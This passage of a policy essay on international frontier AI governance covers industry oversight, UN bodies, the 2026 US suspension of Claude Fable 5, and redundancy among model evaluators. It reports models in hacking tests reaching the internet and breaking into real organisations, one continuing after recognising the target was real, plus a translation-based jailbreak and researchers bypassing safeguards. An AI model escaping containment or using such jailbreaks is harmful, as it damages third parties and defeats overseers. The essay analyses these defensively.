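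The greatest difference is the regulator. If the Standards Authority warned a developer for years and nothing changed, there would be no licence for an American agency to suspend. The government showed in June that it can improvise with export controls, but improvised powers are a poor substitute for ones that companies can foresee. The European Commission comes closer because it can order withdrawals.

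Getting every AI developer to join would also be harder. The American nuclear industry's reactors were all in the country, and their owners needed American licences. Hassabis would apply his tests to frontier models from any country, including open ones, but as TechCentral notes, he doesn't explain how an American body could make Chinese developers take part. The government could bar an untested model from sale in the United States, but it would have trouble stopping people from downloading published weights.

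INPO's example therefore gives only partial support to the body that Hassabis proposed. It seems more useful as a model for inspecting how developers work, a job he barely mentions. INPO watched how people ran reactors every day, rather than testing reactor designs before they went on sale. The July break-in happened inside a test, so a review in the month before release would have come too late to prevent it. A team that had spent two weeks watching how OpenAI's engineers contained their agents might have noticed the weakness. The people best qualified to join such a team work for Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI would have to agree to let them in.

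## The case for equal participation by all states and by civil society

Supporters of equal participation think that people whom a technology can seriously harm should have a say in its rules, both through their governments and through groups independent of any government. They object to any arrangement in which the powerful check one another and everyone else waits for the outcome. If engineers from Anthropic and Google inspected OpenAI in private, for example, the public would learn as little as people living near a badly rated reactor learned from INPO.

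The argument from justice rests on the all-affected principle, which holds that people should be able to influence decisions that affect their important interests. A clinic in Nairobi that relies on an American model depends on decisions made in San Francisco and Washington, where Kenyans cannot vote. Many governments also have little say in international AI governance. In 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118 took part in none. Natorski (2025) likewise observes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that frameworks have multiplied while only a few states take part continuously in the most significant ones.

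The principle supports a voice for everyone more clearly than it supports equal votes for states. If each state has one vote, Saint Kitts and Nevis, with about 50,000 people, counts for as much as India. A government may also use its vote against its own critics, which is one reason to involve civil society.

### Why a wider group might write better rules

Governance by a few countries may also be less effective, because those countries don't see everything that goes wrong. In 2023 three researchers at Brown University translated 520 harmful requests into other languages and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Fewer than 1 percent of the requests succeeded in English, but 79 percent succeeded when an attacker could try several languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Anyone could do this with a free translation tool, so poor testing in Zulu left English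 speakers exposed too. The figure is no guide to current models, because GPT-4 is long obsolete, but testers are still more likely to find the faults they know how to look for.

Enforcement also needs cooperation from many countries, because only a country's own authorities can act against people there who misuse a published model. If Elinor Ostrom was right that people more readily obey rules they think are fair, those authorities will cooperate more when their country helped write the rules.

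Different countries may need different rules to get the same result. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) summarises a Cambridge study of 327 documents and press releases from APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. Asia-Pacific countries let companies try out products under supervision, while the African Union works on more representative datasets. The researchers consider such methods "functionally equivalent". They also point out that most workers in ASEAN countries have informal jobs, so a rule written for companies with legal departments would leave most of the workforce unprotected.

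Policy documents can show what governments intend, but not whether a hiring system in Jakarta discriminates less than one in Berlin. The G20 also includes the United States and China, so the study is weaker evidence about excluded countries than its title suggests.

### Who switched off Claude Fable 5

Most countries use frontier models that they neither build nor regulate. Their users learned how much that can matter in June 2026, when an American order took Anthropic's two newest models offline. Anthropic had released them three days earlier, on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, went to selected partners in cyber defence. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend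 access* (2026).

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Commerce used a procedure that lets it privately notify a single company that an export needs a licence, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* It cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but restricted foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology.

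It is doubtful that either provision applies. Someone who sends a prompt and gets a reply never receives the model's weights or code, so it is hard to say what Anthropic exported. A lawsuit filed on 23 June makes this argument. Commerce has often sent such letters about chips bound for China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter was also the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

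The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards. They had made the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that weaker models, including competitors', could do the same, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

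The US government let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate with it on protocols for these and future models. The commerce secretary kept the option of reimposing the controls. None of these conditions gave foreign governments notice, reasons or a way to appeal, and some European lawmakers described the US government's power over access as a "kill switch".

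In Keohane and Nye's terms, Fable's users were sensitive to the order, but most were not very vulnerable, because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models still worked. They would be far more vulnerable if Washington restricted several American developers at once. Washington came closer to this than it would seem from the single order. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners.

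The law that Amodei wants would help Anthropic by protecting against political favouritism, but it would not necessarily give foreigners any rights. Similarly, TechCentral notes that the standards body Hassabis proposed would give no African government a voice in deciding which models reach African users.

The American government may also have weakened its own position. A foreign company that fears another shutdown has a reason to move to open-weight models, which nobody can switch off even if they turn out to be dangerous.

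### How the UN's panel and dialogue are meant to work

UN members promised a scientific panel in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, together with a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel gathers and assesses existing research but does not test models itself. It must present its findings at every Dialogue, where governments meet with companies, researchers and civil society to discuss how to respond.

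The Secretary-General chose 40 candidates after an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their countries.

The panel first met on 3 March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, a week before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than two weeks after the report came out. The panel can respond to such events in shorter thematic briefs, which it has since begun to publish, but these get less scientific scrutiny than the yearly reports.

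In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) compares current AI policy to regulating road safety without agreed crash tests. Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI and helped lead the Geneva session on safe and trustworthy AI, wants the panel to work with the national testing institutes so that more countries have a say in what gets measured. Both would benefit, since the institutes have testing skill and the panel has members from every region.

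Her example is civil aviation, where governments agreed on a common framework in 1944 and accident rates later fell sharply. The example supports shared rules better than equal power, since the UN's aviation audits work partly because of American flight restrictions.

The Geneva meeting did not settle much. Its co-chairs wrote in their September summary that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will lead the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because they must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact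 in September 2027.

If the panel reported that AI agents often evade monitoring during tests, governments could name incident reporting as a priority in May and confirm it in September. But developers would have no new duty until a state or the EU passed a law. Civil society can speak in New York, but only governments will agree on the common understandings. This fits Natorski's broader finding that states still make the decisions in AI forums that look multi-stakeholder.

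### Scientists, governments and companies

A scientific panel needs distance from governments to be credible, but governments tend to ignore findings they had no part in. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes this dilemma in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The UN's climate panel addresses this by letting governments help choose the questions and approve the summary, while scientists assess the evidence. That makes the summary harder for governments to disown, but a full assessment cycle takes six or seven years, and approval has become harder.

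During the negotiations over the AI panel, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding it and more influence over nominations. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, yet four of the panel's 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company. Governments also limited the UN's agencies to administrative support, because the agencies compete with each other for money and responsibility.

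The governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution that didn't set out how the panel would get its rules of procedure. That saved time but left important matters open, such as how to handle conflicts of interest.

Companies also pay for much of the research the panel reads, a problem that careful selection of members can't solve. Oweke argues that this money skews the field towards commercial uses and away from effects on society. A panel of forty fully independent scientists would still be summarising that literature, and would find more studies of coding assistants than of how AI systems fail in Zulu.

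### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. China presents it as open to every state and intended to spread access to AI and help countries that have fallen behind. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares the plan with 14 other institutions, laws and declarations.

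They recorded who may join each one and gave it up to five points for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. They then scored how strongly its founding text emphasises various principles, using 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined five of the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2, the EU's AI Act −2, and the UN panel and Dialogue 0. Among the cases open to all states, only China's own 2023 declaration came close to WAICO's score. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO was designed to be a universal body that puts development first and sets no political test for members, a position no existing organisation holds. They also found that it had the least machinery, scoring one point out of five.

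The gap in scores may be narrower than it looks. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which is also open to every state, scored +1, half a point below the Chinese declaration. A different judgement on one principle could have made the two scores equal, and nobody has tested whether a second team would give the same scores. The formula also has three positive terms and two negative ones, so scores can range from −2 to +3. And the comparison is between China's opening statement of intent and laws that governments had negotiated for years.

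WAICO was still a proposal when the study appeared in June 2026. Guey and colleagues predicted that mostly developing countries would join, that membership would have no political condition, and that there would be little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a group built around democratic values. China has since founded WAICO, so these predictions can be checked against its charter and list of members.

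This measure of openness counts only states. An organisation could get the highest score while excluding unions, journalists and opposition parties from its work, so WAICO might reduce inequality between governments without helping people whose government ignores them.

### When a seat is worth little

Critics of multi-stakeholder forums think companies gain more from them than civil society does. A company can cite the campaigners taking part as evidence that it listens, without changing its plans.

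The philosopher Thomas Metzinger served on the European Commission's 52-member expert group on AI, where he worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. By his account, industry members objected to the phrase, and the 2019 guidelines used "critical concerns" instead. EU legislators later banned some of the practices he had worried about, including certain kinds of social scoring.

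In 2020 the digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI, saying it had seen no sign that membership changed the companies' attitudes. The same year MSI Integrity, a non-profit that had studied multi-stakeholder initiatives for a decade, published a review of 40 of them across many industries. It concluded that they can be useful for learning and building trust, but don't reliably hold companies to account or provide a remedy for people whose rights are abused.

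A defender could answer that campaigners learn things at these meetings that they couldn't learn outside, and that they can always leave. Leaving gives them some power if a company needs their presence, but the company loses very little if another group will take their place.

### What civil society can do without a seat

Outsiders can produce evidence without anyone's permission. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' commercial software for identifying gender from photographs. The error rate reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but was at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. A follow-up study found that all three companies' software had improved, while software from two companies not covered by the first study made many errors with darker-skinned women. Publicity seems to have led at least the named companies to improve. This method suits products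 that anyone can buy, but is of little use for a model that a developer runs only internally.

Campaigners can also sue. A group of Dutch organisations, joined by the trade union federation FNV, challenged a government system that combined personal data to predict who might commit welfare fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind the system violated the right to private life, and the government stopped using it. The organisations won because European law protected that right and Dutch law let them sue on the public's behalf. A similar group in Illinois could only ask the attorney general to enforce the state's law on frontier developers.

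Whistleblowers can reveal things that tests and lawsuits would miss, such as a decision to stop an evaluation early. California's 2025 frontier AI law protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but only if their work involves assessing or managing such risks. An engineer in another department might see the same danger and get no protection from that law. Campaign groups can pay for lawyers, help employees find a lawful way to report, and press legislators to protect more employees.

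### The Bangladesh Accord

Unions have shown that civil society can go further and make companies answer to it under a binding contract. On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors checking working conditions had visited factories in the building without preventing the disaster. Within a month two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, had signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with the first clothing brands. More than 200 companies eventually joined. It worked like this:

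1. Independent engineers inspected the factories that supplied the brands, and the Accord published their reports.
2. Each factory had to make repairs by a deadline. The brands had to make sure that it could afford them, and stop buying from any factory that refused.
3. A committee with equal numbers of company and union representatives, chaired by the International Labour Organization, heard disputes.
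4. Either side could take a dispute on to binding arbitration, and courts in the company's home country could enforce the result.

In 2016 the unions brought cases against two brands, accusing them of failing to make their suppliers carry out repairs on time. The arbitrators ruled that they could hear the claims, and both companies then settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories. By 2018 the roughly 1,600 factories under the Accord had fixed about 85 percent of the dangers found in the first inspections.

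It had weaknesses too. The cases took more than a year to settle, and the brands' names stayed secret. Bangladeshi factory owners and the government resisted foreign oversight, and in 2020 a national body with factory owners on its board took over the inspections.

An AI version might be a contract between consumer groups, unions and large business customers. A bank that signed would promise to buy only from developers that allow independent tests and fix serious faults by a deadline. If the bank kept buying from a developer that missed the deadline, a union could take the bank to arbitration.

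But the bank would have less power over its supplier than the clothing brands had, because there are only a few frontier developers, while a brand could choose among thousands of factories. Engineers also know what keeps a building standing, but there is no agreed test for whether an AI system is safe. And garment workers had unions to sue for them, whereas the future victims of an AI-designed pathogen have no organisation that could do so. The Accord is therefore a better model for harms at work, such as unfair dismissal by software, than for catastrophes.

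### Does wide participation take too long?

A government that thinks a model is dangerous can't wait for 193 countries to agree. This is the most serious practical objection to equal participation, and the slow trade rounds described earlier support it.

But large groups aren't always slow. The UN panel published its first report about ten months after the General Assembly created it. The Accord took less than a month, partly because labour groups already had the text of an earlier agreement that only two companies had been willing to sign. Both examples have limits, since the panel only had to write a report and the Accord's negotiators were responding to a disaster.

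Participation can also come after an urgent decision. Commerce could have suspended Fable on 12 June and given its evidence to an international review group, which would have had ten days to say whether the suspension should continue. Users would still have lost the model on the first night, but foreign governments would have learned why and had a chance to object. The Call for Control's proposal to convene states when a model crosses a threshold could be a starting point. But the American government would have to share sensitive evidence with foreigners, and it voted against even appointing the UN's scientists.

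## Whether overlapping bodies back each other up or leave gaps

All four views would give frontier AI more than one overseer. Even a central institution would work alongside national regulators, and an industry body would have government backing. The hope is that one overseer will catch what another misses. Kerry and colleagues expect a network of bodies to keep working when one fails, as the internet does when a link breaks, but that works only if the bodies don't tend to fail together.

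### What four checks are worth

Suppose four organisations check a model before release, and each misses 10 percent of dangerous faults. If their misses are independent, one organisation's miss tells us nothing about whether the others will miss too. The chance that all four miss a given fault is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or 0.01 percent. Of 10,000 dangerous faults, one organisation would miss 1,000 and all four together would miss one.

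Now suppose all four rely on the same test, which fails 5 percent of the time. When it fails, nobody finds the fault. When it works, each organisation still misses 10 percent on its own. The chance that all four miss becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0501

or about 5 percent, some 500 times as many. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one fault disables several safeguards at once because all of them rely on the same thing. A fifth organisation, or a fiftieth, would hardly help if it used the same test.

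Even a small shared cause can account for most of the faults that all four organisations miss. If each organisation misses 10 percent of faults, and a tenth of those misses come from a cause common to all four, then about 1 percent of faults will get past all of them. That is a hundred times the 0.01 percent expected if their misses were independent.

People can also make the same mistakes without sharing equipment. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers, working separately, each wrote a program to the same specification. Across a million test inputs, several programs failed on the same input far more often than independent errors would explain. Some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. AI evaluators read the same papers, and many use language models to grade test answers, which may add another shared weakness.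 In 2025 Elliot Kim and co-authors found that when two language models both got a question on one leaderboard wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

The figure of 0.01 percent also depends on one alarm being enough to stop a release. If two of the four organisations have to raise the alarm, they will miss 0.37 percent of faults. If all four have to, as in a body that acts only by consensus, they will miss about 34 percent, more than three times as many as one organisation acting alone. But if one alarm is enough and each organisation wrongly raises the alarm about 10 percent of safe models, the four will block about 34 percent of safe models.

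### One contractor and four developers

In the summer of 2026 it emerged that four rival developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, had all relied on the same contractor, an Israeli security company called Irregular, to test how well their models could hack. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into simulated computers and find a hidden piece of information. The models should not have been able to reach the internet, but some did and broke into the systems of real organisations.

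After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during one of OpenAI's own tests, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude models got into the systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, a mistake Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding with the company Irregular. Anthropic said neither company had noticed the problem before the review, and nor had the two victims it managed to reach.

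Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular notified OpenAI of an incident involving its models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that a model had exploited a real website because Irregular's fictional target happened to have the same name. Meta made its disclosure the next day. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*.

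Google confirmed only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Google said that it had no need to announce anything because its safety checks had worked, with the model stopping each time before doing further damage (ETV Bharat, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026). But Irregular had told all four developers about the problem in late July (Constantin, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, 2026), and the public learned of it in stages over seven weeks.

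Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the disclosures to one underlying issue in a single test scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of three different scenarios, only one of which involved the clash of names. The common factor in the incidents was the internet connection. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Irregular's post gave no total, and adding up the developers' figures wouldn't give an accurate one, because models from different developers attacked the same website.

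The calculation above was about dangerous models that pass their tests. Here the test itself was unsafe, but the mechanism was the same, because one wrong setting weakened every safeguard. Besides the isolated network, a developer could rely on staff who monitored the logs and on the model's own training, but both depended on the belief that there was no internet connection. Staff had little reason to look for attacks on outsiders, and the model, which had been told it was in a simulation, mistook a real company for part of the exercise.

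The models' own restraint was only a partial exception. Anthropic's newest model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but the older Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising the same thing. Six runs are too few to show that newer models are safer.

Checking before each test whether the machines could reach the internet would have been far more reliable than reading more transcripts. Someone who picked 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six. But Irregular says it usually has only 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

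A less noticeable fault could have done more harm. If a shared test had understated every model's hacking ability, four developers might have published reassuring results in the same month, and a regulator would probably have taken their agreement as confirmation. None of the companies has suggested that this happened, but if it had, no owner of a real website would have alerted them.

One advantage of sharing a contractor was that Irregular could fix the problem for all its customers at once, and could tell OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic. If each developer had used its own contractor, the others would have known from Anthropic's discovery that they should check for a fault, but not where to look. However, the fault had gone unnoticed since April.

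A different evaluator would not have been enough to prevent such incidents. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access during tests so they could download tools as a real attacker would. It recorded 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute hadn't told the agents what they could use the internet for. But its monitoring didn't depend on the agents staying inside the test, so it still picked up unusual data transfers three days after the tests began. According to OpenAI, staff contained the activity within about an hour.

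### Gaps and duplicated work

A gap can open between overseers when each does its own job and assumes someone else is doing the rest. The political scientist Scott Sagan described this risk in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites. Extra guards can make everyone less careful, he wrote, because each expects the others to catch an intruder. He also warned that people take bigger risks when they believe a backup will protect them.

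On 17 April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, caused an explosion that killed 15 people. Several agencies had some responsibility for the depot. The Environmental Protection Agency's accident rules covered the ammonia stored there but not the ammonium nitrate that exploded. The workplace safety agency had last inspected the depot in 1985. The Department of Homeland Security had rules for large stores of ammonium nitrate, but the company hadn't reported its stock to them. The Texas health department had a report listing up to 270 tons, but the department was not responsible for preventing an explosion, and Homeland Security didn't know about the report.

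Testing before release could become a gap of this kind in AI. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers it, Illinois requires reports of only some incidents, and a developer may leave the details to its contractor. Developers also remove safeguards for these tests to measure what the model can do. Anthropic acknowledges that this is safe only if the test environment keeps the model contained, and says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the break-ins. Removing safeguards resembles the risk-taking Sagan described, although the developers had a good reason for it.

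Overlap can also waste effort. In the United States, the Agriculture Department inspects meat and poultry products while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects most other food, so a factory that makes pizzas with and without pepperoni is inspected by both. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found about 1,450 factories that both agencies inspected. It suggested that the Agriculture Department's inspectors, who visited every day, could do the FDA's work there too.

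A second inspection can be useful because the second inspector may notice what the first overlooked. But two inspectors who fill in similar forms for different offices add more cost than safety. The problem is worse in AI because skilled testers are scarce. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's AI evaluation institute suggests first asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. By that standard, repeating another institute's test is worthwhile if a different result would delay a release, but hard to justify if the developer would release the model anyway.

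### Forum shopping and conflicting rules

Overlap also lets governments and companies shop for a favourable forum. Karen Alter and Sophie Meunier, in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (2009), distinguish this forum shopping from two more ambitious strategies. A government can move the subject to another institution to try to change the rules over time, or it can deliberately create a contradictory rule elsewhere to gain more freedom to choose which one to follow.

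Marc Busch's 2007 article on forum shopping in trade, *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, includes a dispute over magazines. In 1995 Canada imposed an 80 percent tax on the advertising revenue of Canadian editions of foreign magazines that mostly reused foreign articles. The United States could have complained under the North American Free Trade Agreement, but that agreement exempted cultural industries. The United States went to the World Trade Organization (WTO) instead and won in 1997. Busch argued that governments also consider how useful a ruling will be later. A WTO victory could discourage many other countries from protecting their magazines, while a regional one would have mattered mainly to Canada and Mexico.

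AI has no comparable court, but governments can already choose between the UN, the G7 and China's new organisation in Shanghai. Guey and colleagues draw on a theory of "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to challenge an existing one's rules. Companies may also get more choice if countries recognise each other's tests, because a developer could then take its model to the most lenient accredited tester and sell it in all of those countries.

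Conflicting rules can leave a company with no lawful choice. SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, kept copies of its data in the United States. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury ordered it to hand over records that might help trace terrorists' money. SWIFT obeyed, and in 2006 Belgium's privacy commission concluded that it had broken data protection law. SWIFT later opened a data centre in Switzerland to keep European messages out of its American one, and in 2010 the EU and the United States agreed on terms for American access to the data.

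An AI developer could be in SWIFT's position if the European Commission demanded records that the American government had forbidden it to send abroad. This is plausible because the US government reportedly asked developers not to share unreleased models with Britain's institute. SWIFT had years to move its data, but a dispute over a dangerous model could need to be settled within days.

### Who answers for a failure

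When many organisations share the work of regulating, none is responsible for the whole, so it is hard to say who should answer when something goes wrong. The legal scholar Julia Black examined this problem in *Constructing and Contesting Legitimacy and Accountability in Polycentric Regulatory Regimes* (2008). Black also notes that these organisations face audiences that want different things, so an organisation may lose the trust of one group by doing what another expects.

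After the break-ins, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask about Meta's own containment and monitoring. Meta had already blamed Irregular. When a reporter asked Irregular whether the problem had affected other clients, a spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and they could not go into further details (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google was a client, but the public didn't learn about its case for another six weeks.

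Irregular later said it had timed its report to follow its customers' statements, out of respect for their processes. This fits Black's argument, because Irregular behaved as a contractor's customers would expect, but the organisations its tests had harmed were not customers and had never agreed to take part. In August The Record reported that neither Irregular nor its clients had said whether they had told any regulator. Google said in September that it had notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.

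Anthropic took a better approach and said it would make its fixes as if it alone were responsible. But this was voluntary, and Google could just as freely say nothing. A law or contract could settle who is responsible in advance by making the developer answerable for any test of its model, whoever runs it. Victims and regulators would then know whom to approach, and the developer could recover its costs from a careless contractor.

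Having several watchers helped bring out the facts. Journalists exposed Google's case. IT Pro reported that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", citing 80 incidents, including the one at Hugging Face. A court can make a company produce records that a reporter or a senator can only ask for, but a lawsuit usually begins after the harm.

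### More than a hundred institutions

In *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, Johannes Geith, a political scientist at Stockholm University, maps the international institutions that deal with AI. He describes them along four dimensions, which roughly mean how many institutions there are (scale), how varied they are (diversity), how far they overlap (density) and whether any has authority over the others (hierarchy). His data run from 2015 to 2024, so they show how the field grew.

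Guey and colleagues call the mapping the first systematic analysis of AI's regime complex. They report that it covers more than a hundred institutions, which form no hierarchy and are concentrated in Europe, and that many of them do similar work.

These conditions make gaps and duplication more likely. Without a hierarchy, nobody has the authority to divide a task between two institutions or settle their disagreements. The concentration in Europe suggests that problems elsewhere get less attention. If many institutions do similar work, some necessary jobs may be left undone, particularly expensive ones. For example, very few international bodies can test a frontier model, while almost any of them can publish principles for safe AI.

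But the mapping can't show whether the overlap protects anyone. A hundred institutions could correct one another's mistakes if each investigated AI risks for itself, but would tend to repeat them if all relied on the same few experts and reports. Research on AI governance has to separate describing institutions from judging them, as Tallberg and colleagues proposed, and the mapping only describes them. In *The AI governance regime complex*, Geith (2026) goes further by comparing AI with other international issues and drawing out the implications for effective governance.

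Other counts give very different totals because they cover different things. Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) uses a database of 734 AI initiatives from 78 countries and regional organisations, as of 2024. The database includes national policies, so the larger number doesn't mean there are seven times as many international overseers as Geith found.

### Ten testing institutes

Governments have begun to build a more useful kind of overlap by having their technical institutes test models together. In November 2024 they set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten current members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

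In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops the word "safety", and the members now concentrate on how to measure what AI systems do. They can agree on methods, but the network has no power to demand a model or block a release. Members also still have national interests. NIST (2026), which houses the American testing centre, said the centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

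The network has run three joint testing exercises. The first, in 2024, was a trial on one of Meta's open models. The second tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and every current member except the United States took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry. The teams tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, using more than 6,000 translated prompts about five kinds of harm.

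The member institutes found that the strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm. Human graders sometimes disagreed with the language model that graded the answers. An institute that tested only in English would have missed the differences between languages, and one that relied only on automatic grading would have missed the disagreements between graders. Because the members contributed different languages and knowledge, their overlapping work revealed problems that they could not have found by running the same English test ten times.

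The third exercise, published in July 2025, dealt with AI agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The teams mainly aimed to find weaknesses in the test methods and paid less attention to comparing the models or one another's scores.

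The exercises give good reasons to test in several ways, but they don't show how often two institutes would disagree about whether the same model is dangerous. To find out, the network could plant known faults in a model, let each institute choose its own tests, and record which faults each one missed. That would replace the invented figures of 10 and 5 percent with measured ones and show how many of the misses the institutes share.

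In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, around the time they completed their first guidance for third-party evaluators. UK AISI says the guidance covers how to choose a test, draw out a model's full abilities, keep logs and make results comparable. But if every institute follows the same method, they will all share any blind spot it has. The institutes could reduce this risk by standardising how they report tests while continuing to use different ones. Canada's institute recommends disclosing a test's purpose and method but withholding sensitive details, including cyber datasets that could help attackers or end up in a model's training data.

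### When overlap protects

Suppose the four organisations in the earlier example split into two pairs, and each pair uses a different test. Each test still fails 5 percent of the time, but now independently of the other. A pair misses

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

of dangerous faults, and the chance that both pairs miss the same one is

0.0595 × 0.0595 ≈ 0.0035

or about 0.35 percent. The same four organisations would miss about a fourteenth as many faults as when they all used one test. Doubling their number without changing the test would have achieved almost nothing. A funder with money for one more project should therefore usually pay for a new kind of test before paying for another organisation to run the old one.

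Two tests back each other up only if they look for the same danger. Britain's institute has tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, while the American centre has worked on the security of the company's agents. This division of work is sensible and closes a gap, but it provides no backup, because the Americans weren't looking for ways to get help with a pathogen that the British testers might have missed.

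Good records also help people trace a fault once somebody finds it. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether an evaluator that discovers a mistake months later can tell a customer which of its tests were affected. It suggests that every evaluation should leave a "receipt", much as engineers record which version of their software they ran, with which settings and with whose approval. With such records, Irregular's customers could have searched for the faulty setting directly. If a regulator could also see which contractors each developer used, it might notice, before something went wrong, that four safety reports depended on one company.

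Under OpenAI's agreement with four outside evaluators, the teams will use different methods and study partly overlapping subjects, so one has a fair chance of noticing what another has missed. IT Pro reports that Apollo will look for covert behaviour, while Goodfire analyses models during training. METR will assess alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend) and the monitoring meant to catch a model that doesn't. Transluce will look for what OpenAI's own alignment tests leave out. But all four get their access from OpenAI, and if it gave them incomplete records of a training run, they could all miss the same danger.

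## Whether evaluators can be independent of the companies they evaluate

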